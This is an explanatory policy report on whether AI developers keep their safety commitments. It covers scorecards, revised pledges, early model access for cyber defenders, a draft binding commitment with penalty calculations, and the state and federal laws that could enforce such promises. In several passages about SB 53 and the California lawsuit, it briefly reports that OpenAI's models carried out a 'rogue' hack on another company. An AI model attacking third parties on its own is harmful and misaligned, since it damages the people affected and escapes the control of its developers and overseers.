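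The cases above are the ones that attracted attention, so they may give too bleak a picture. A more systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws in its AI systems.

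A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
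| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Palantir | 37% or 47% |
| Scale AI | 37% or 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53 percent. Wang and colleagues give two totals each for Palantir and Scale AI. They also give two averages, 17 and 23 percent, for protecting model weights, one of the weakest areas. The difference between those averages comes entirely from Palantir, which has no points there in one version and full marks in the other. It does not affect the main result, because most companies published nothing that earned a point in this area.

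These scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company that had excellent security but never described it would get zero, and Wang and colleagues accept that companies can have good reasons to keep such details private. The average score for labeling AI-made audio and images was also high, at 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such models received the points automatically.

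OpenAI ranked first when Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, and it got the point for advancing safety research in the same year that it broke up its superalignment team. Those commitments did not include OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge, so a company could earn the point for doing some research while breaking a promise about how much. Wang and colleagues also scored each company only once, so their results cannot show whether it was keeping its promises better or worse than before.

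The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, grades companies repeatedly, so its index can show change. In summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's reply that the index penalizes open models that customers can fit with their own controls. A company's rank can also improve because other companies got worse. To show whether promises are weakening, a scorecard would have to track the same promises, in their original wording, from year to year.

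### What happened to defenders' access

In August 2026, several researchers lost access to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program. Five of them told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked it, according to *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, a summary by the financial news site SentiSense. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one of the researchers that it was "an issue on our end". OpenAI was tightening its own security at the time, so people understandably suspected that the cut was deliberate.

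Five cases in a program meant for thousands of people are consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but also with a small, targeted removal. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many accounts lost access, on what dates, and how many it restored. Even an honest error matters to a defender in the middle of an investigation, and OpenAI's announcements did not commit it to giving notice or to restoring access by a set date.

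Glasswing's terms changed in defenders' favor. When Anthropic loosened its partners' confidentiality agreements in May, it said the program had "matured", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*. Anthropic was also under pressure. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to complain that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks. A week before the change became public, OpenAI had launched Daybreak, which let anyone ask for a scan of their code. If Daybreak influenced Anthropic, competition made a defense-first program more open. Both companies have also offered more credits and approved more organizations since the spring.

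Defense-first promises are still vulnerable to the same kinds of weakening:

| Way of weakening | Closest case so far | How outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target without notice | Anthropic's report due on 6 July, if the May update was not that report | Check on the due date |
| Exception for rivals | None in writing | Compare versions of the promise |
| Redefined trigger | "Highly robust safeguards", with no test of what that means | Ask for the test before the release |
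| Quiet edit | "At their request" disappeared from a label on Anthropic's dashboard | Save copies of the page |
| Easier measure | OpenAI counting approved organizations, when it promised defenders priority | Ask who got each model, and when |

No developer has promised defenders a minimum head start, so none has needed an exception for rivals' releases. A developer that made this promise would probably ask for such an exception. It would be reasonable if a rival had already released an equivalent model, since waiting would then protect nobody. But if the exception also covered a rival that was only "on track to" release one, as in Anthropic's old footnote, the developer could end the head start based on a forecast that outsiders could not check.

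### Telling learning from retreat

Companies should be able to correct a bad promise, as happened with the White House commitments. In July 2023, these covered only models more powerful than anything on the market, so a company behind the frontier might never have had to act. That September, the White House strengthened the commitments by changing the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

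The timing of a revision can help show why a company made it. A company that changes a threshold a year before any model approaches it has less to gain than one that changes it two weeks after struggling to rule out that a model had reached it. Anthropic's decision on insiders raises the same concern, because it came the month the company first had to meet the standard. Neither case proves bad faith, since people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they try to apply it. But a company in that position could meet the old standard once, or explain publicly why it can't, before adopting the new one.

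Anthropic's revisions have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026, it gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it required itself to disclose when it removes material from a public report. The same July revision reduced the number of employees entitled to the full reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. In February, Anthropic had pointed to wide circulation among employees as a check on its redactions. It said the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information justified the narrower access, which is plausible, but fewer people can now object if the public version leaves out too much.

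Anthropic said that testing every six months instead of every three would produce better tests. The best evidence for this would be results, and the company could publish how many dangerous abilities each round found and how many it later turned out to have missed. If the six-month tests found more, the company learned something, but if they found no more and models went longer without a check, the change mostly saved it work.

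A developer that shortens defenders' head start could face a similar test. Suppose it cuts the period from 60 days to 30 and says this is because defenders now patch faster. It should publish patching times for the same group of programs before and after the change, and state how slow patching would have to get for it to restore the 60 days. If patching slows again and the period stays at 30 days, faster patching was probably not the reason for the cut.

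## How could a promise be written so that breaking it is visible and costly?

A developer could make a defense-first promise more believable by giving up some of its freedom to interpret and change the promise. The draft below is for an invented Company X and uses the same 60 days and 40 organizations as the audit example.

### A draft commitment

1. Trigger. The outside laboratory named in the annex will run Test T on every new X model within 7 days of the model's first use inside X. It will test any version with filters as a separate model, after two weeks of trying to get past them. The duties below apply to each model that scores at least 10 points above the best model any developer has in general release.
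2. Head start. X will offer the model to the defenders in clause 3 within 7 days of that score. No other customer will get it until 60 days after 32 of the 40 have first used it. If another developer puts a model with an equal score into general release, the 60 days end that day.
3. Defenders. X will admit 10 organizations that maintain open-source software, 10 that run water, power or hospital systems, 10 makers of widely used products, 5 security firms with mostly small customers, and 5 drawn by lot from other qualified applicants. X may replace any that has not started within 14 days. Until general release, they may use the model only for security work.
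4. Maintainers. With every serious flaw it reports, X will send a tested patch or pay the maintainers to write one. It will send no project more reports a week than its maintainers have agreed to handle.
5. Ledger. X will publish the date of each step in clauses 1 and 2 within one working day, and a monthly count of flaws found, reported and fixed. An outside service will timestamp every entry.
6. Attestation. Within 30 days of each general release, and at least once a year, an auditor X did not choose will publish the results of agreed procedures. X cannot delay or edit the report.
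7. Changes. X will publish any change to this text, with its reasons, 90 days before the change takes effect. No change will apply to a model already in use inside X.
8. Consequence. For each day by which X cuts the head start short, a bank will pay $25 million from X's guarantee into an independent fund for open-source security, up to $1.5 billion. If the auditor's report is missing on its due date, the bank will pay the full amount.

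| Clause | What it costs X | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Testing fees, and the choice of when the duty starts | X calls a large advance minor |
| Head start | Up to about $1.1 billion in sales, in the example below | "First" turns out to mean a few hours |
| Defenders | Vetting, support and some disappointed customers | X's best customers get every place |
| Maintainers | About $7.5 million for 5,000 reports, at 10 hours each and $150 an hour | Reports pile up without fixes |
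| Ledger | Staff time; rivals learn when X made its advance | Nobody outside can calculate the head start |
| Attestation | Fees, and the risk of a bad report that X can't suppress | X publishes only the good results |
| Changes | At least 90 more days under a rule X now thinks is wrong | X drops the promise as soon as it hurts |
| Consequence | About $15 million a year, if the bank charges 1 percent | A breach costs nothing |

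Nearly all the cost comes from the head start. The wording of the trigger can reduce that cost, because it lets X sell a filtered version immediately if the laboratory can't get a high score from that version.

The trigger is also the easiest clause to cheat on. X could hide a model's first use or deliberately make the model perform badly, so the auditor would need to compare the laboratory's dates and scores with X's internal ones. Someone would also have to replace Test T before the leading models reach its maximum score, because once they do, no model could beat the others by 10 points.

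### How large does the penalty have to be?

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that it gets caught and has to pay, F is the penalty, and G is what it gains by breaking the promise.

Suppose X earns $17 billion in a quarter, a realistic figure for a leading developer in late 2026, and the new model would bring in 10 percent of that, or $1.7 billion. That is about $18.5 million a day, so X would gain about $1.1 billion by releasing the model 60 days early. If there is a 30 percent chance that X has to pay the penalty, the penalty must exceed about $3.7 billion to outweigh that gain.

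The probability p can be low even though nobody can hide a general release, because somebody also has to prove that the release broke the promise and then make X pay. If outsiders notice 90 percent of breaches and a third of those end in payment, p is 30 percent.

The $1.1 billion is probably too high, because it counts revenue instead of profit and treats every delayed sale as lost. Some buyers would wait, and others would be switching from X's older models. But X could gain more than that if an early release won customers who would otherwise have signed long contracts with a rival. The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter X from releasing early, first for the full gain and then for half of it.

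| Chance of paying | Gain of $1.1 billion | Gain of $550 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 30% | $3.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 60% | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 90% | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |

It's much cheaper for an honest company to raise the chance that it would have to pay for breaking its promise than to put up a larger penalty. The ledger, the auditor and the bank guarantee in the draft raise that chance. With them, a penalty of $25 million a day is enough as long as the chance is above 74 percent. The penalty is charged daily because a company that owed a fixed sum after one day would have no reason to stop breaking the promise. By this measure, the $20 million penalty in the invented promise at the start of the report was far too small, because X would earn it back in about 26 hours.

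A company that breaks a promise can also lose customers. If R is the value of that loss, the condition becomes p × (F + R) > G. If customers worth 5 percent of X's revenue left for a year, X would lose $3.4 billion, and a formal penalty of about $300 million would be enough. If only 1 percent left, X would lose $680 million, and the penalty would still have to be about $3 billion. The 1 percent loss seems more likely, because most customers want the new model as soon as possible and the defenders harmed by an early release are a small part of the business. Staff who joined because of the promise might also leave, though that loss is harder to estimate in dollars.

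### Penalties that already exist

No law requires a company to give defenders a head start, but several could apply once it has promised one.

| Source | Who can act | What the company could pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Far too little |
| California's unfair competition law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | Up to $2,500 per violation, with no fixed total | Depends on how a court counts violations |
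| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The commission | Often nothing the first time, then possibly billions | Slow |
| Securities law | Investors and the securities regulator | Mainly investors' losses | An early release may raise the share price |
| Government contracts | The government; whistleblowers on its behalf | Up to three times the government's loss, plus fines | The contract has to include the promise |
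| Bank guarantee | The bank, on the auditor's report | Whatever the company offers | The company has to volunteer |

SB 53 comes closest to enforcing a developer's own promises. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer of the largest models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to comply with the safety framework it publishes. If X wrote its 60-day head start for defenders into that framework, releasing the model early would be a violation. X would also have to publish a report no later than the day it first gave a new model to an outside party, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model. Giving defenders access would usually seem to trigger this requirement, so outsiders would know when the head start began. Employees who assess these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

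The fine is tiny compared with the gain. X would earn $1 million from the new model in about 78 minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. X would earn that in about 13 hours. A fine may also be unlikely. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

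SB 53 has another gap that the draft's notice clause would close. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so X could drop the 60 days on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain itself a month later. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A promise meant to slow down human attackers is a poor fit for a framework about such events. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not even cover the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on another company in July.

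A dispute over California's SB 53 shows how much precise wording helps. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that committed it to rating each new model from one to three in four risk categories, including cyber offense and loss of control. The Midas Project looked for those ratings in the safety documents for OpenAI's next three major releases and found none. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the watchdog alleged at least three violations and that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, anyone could check the documents for the ratings, which would not have been possible if it had promised only to "assess risks carefully".

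Other states have followed California. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In July, Illinois passed a law requiring yearly audits, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). X might therefore be able to add its defense-first promise to an audit it already has to buy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors this kind of law because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

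### Older laws with larger penalties

Some general laws against misleading the public allow much larger sums. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards for testing models and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The allegations concern the safety of tests, not access for defenders, but the same argument could apply to a company that advertised a head start for defenders and did not give it.

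Under the unfair competition law, a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 communications. At that rate, a penalty of $3.7 billion would take about 3 million violations. A company with many millions of users could conceivably reach that number, although a court might find the total excessive.

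The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices anywhere in the United States. In October 2026, it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The 50-page demand sent to each company covers marketing materials as well as security incidents and safeguards, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC could compare such documents with what a company did.

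The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek heavy penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it, more than the $3.7 billion in the example. So the FTC could deter a second broken promise much better than a first. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which would be easier to show for a hospital that chose X because of the head start than for someone who uses X's model to write emails.

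If a company's share offering documents contain a materially false statement, investors who bought the shares can recover the resulting losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Courts often dismiss claims about vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A precise promise exposes the company to more risk, which is one reason lawyers advise against making one. Investors can sue only if they lose money, though, and they might welcome the release of a popular model 60 days early. They would be more likely to lose money from fines or canceled contracts afterward.

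Curi notes that Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny and that the FTC's inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. If a $1.5 billion guarantee were at stake, X would probably have to describe it to investors too, which would give analysts a reason to read the ledger.

A government agency could write the 60 days into a contract to buy the model. If X knowingly lied about meeting that term to get paid, the government could recover three times its loss under the False Claims Act. A whistleblower who brought the case could receive up to 30 percent of the money recovered, so an employee with access to the logs would have a strong reason to come forward. A federal contract could also weaken a promise, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with such a contract.

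### Penalties a company sets for itself

X could put cash in escrow, an account held by a third party that releases the money only under agreed conditions. A bank guarantee serves the same purpose without tying up the cash. It also avoids most of the delay and uncertainty of a lawsuit, because the bank needs to see only the auditor's report. X gains nothing by obstructing the audit, since a missing report triggers full payment.

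X's contracts with the 40 defenders could also prohibit early general release. Any defender could then ask a court to stop the release, and if the court did, X would lose the gain from releasing early as well as facing a penalty. But a defender would have to notice the plan in time and be willing to sue a supplier it depends on. Promising defenders large fixed payments for a breach would be less reliable, because American courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of proportion to the likely harm. Dividing $1.5 billion among 40 organizations would give each $37.5 million, which a court might find disproportionate. X's lawyers would have to design the bank guarantee to satisfy the same rule.

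### Would precise promises help attackers?

Attackers would learn from the ledger that X has a much better model, that defenders are using it, and roughly when everyone else will get it. Attackers who already know of unpatched flaws might hurry to use them. Thieves could also use a list of the 40 organizations to choose whose accounts to steal.

The draft therefore names types of defenders instead of organizations, and publishes counts instead of flaws. Aspen Digital's paper by Comcast employees similarly argues that vulnerability disclosure became faster and safer because people could see the process, not the flaws themselves. SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of a required document to protect cybersecurity, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. X could follow the same rule for the remaining secrets in its ledger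 and show the originals to the auditor.

Attackers can also learn a lot from the patches that defenders publish, whether or not X has made a promise. They can learn much less from the date of a test score.

### Would companies stop promising anything?

There is some evidence that companies would promise less if they could be fined for breaking their promises. Anthropic publishes one framework to comply with SB 53 and a separate, voluntary one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which may go beyond the law. OpenAI's two frameworks are related in a similar way. A lawyer at either company would have good reason to put the ambitious promises in the voluntary document, where breaking them carries no fine.

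SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise nothing, because they write the frameworks that bind them. A company that promises defenders a 60-day head start and delivers 50 days has broken the law, a risk it could have avoided by making no promise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats how detailed these frameworks must be as one of the main choices California still has to make. If the state required every large developer to commit to some head start, even a short one, silence would no longer be an option.

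Companies sometimes accept binding rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would prevent developers from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By then its models had attacked another company, so OpenAI may have made the request more because of pressure than because it would willingly take on duties in calmer times.

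A developer that finds the whole draft too risky could begin with a 14-day head start for defenders and a smaller guarantee. A short head start that defenders can count on may help them more than a longer one the developer can cancel, because a hospital, for example, can schedule staff for a period it knows it will get.

### What if a rival releases first?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because careless rivals might not stop. But giving defenders a head start is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, since X can keep training models and selling its existing ones. The draft also ends X's wait on the day a rival puts an equal model into general release. If that happens on day 20, X has given up about $370 million in sales instead of $1.1 billion, and defenders have had a 20-day head start.

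X might still lose more than that. Customers X would have had by releasing first may move to the rival on day 20 and stay there. X could make its promise depend on rivals signing the same text, but then each company could wait for the others indefinitely. A rule requiring consultation before a rival's release, like the no-undercut rules for exports, would need the rival's cooperation. Anthropic's policy favors having outside bodies judge the safety of all leading developers, perhaps through voluntary arrangements at first. Such a body could also run Test T for everyone, so X and its rivals would at least agree on when a model counts as equal.

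### Do favored partners get an unfair advantage?

A model that is unusually good at finding flaws is often good at other work too. A bank with 60 days of early access could use it to write trading software, and a security firm could advertise a service that no competitor can match. The Comcast employees warn that selective access can shape customers' decisions and distort competition within an industry.

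For this reason the draft limits early use to security work, reserves most places for particular kinds of organization and fills some of them by lot. X would have to check whether requests were for security work, and it would miss some that weren't. It could also admit direct competitors at the same time, so that one bank does not get the model while its main rival waits. Security firms are the hardest case because they sell security work. X could require them to use part of their early access to help organizations that can't pay, such as small water utilities.

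Early access also brings costs. The Comcast employees point out that infrastructure operators have to pay for repairs sooner when a model finds their flaws faster. A water utility that learns of 200 flaws in a week may need money and engineers before it can benefit, and the draft's clause on maintainers would not provide it with either. X would have to extend that support to the utilities in clause 3, or some of the 40 places would go to organizations that could fix few of the flaws they learned about.
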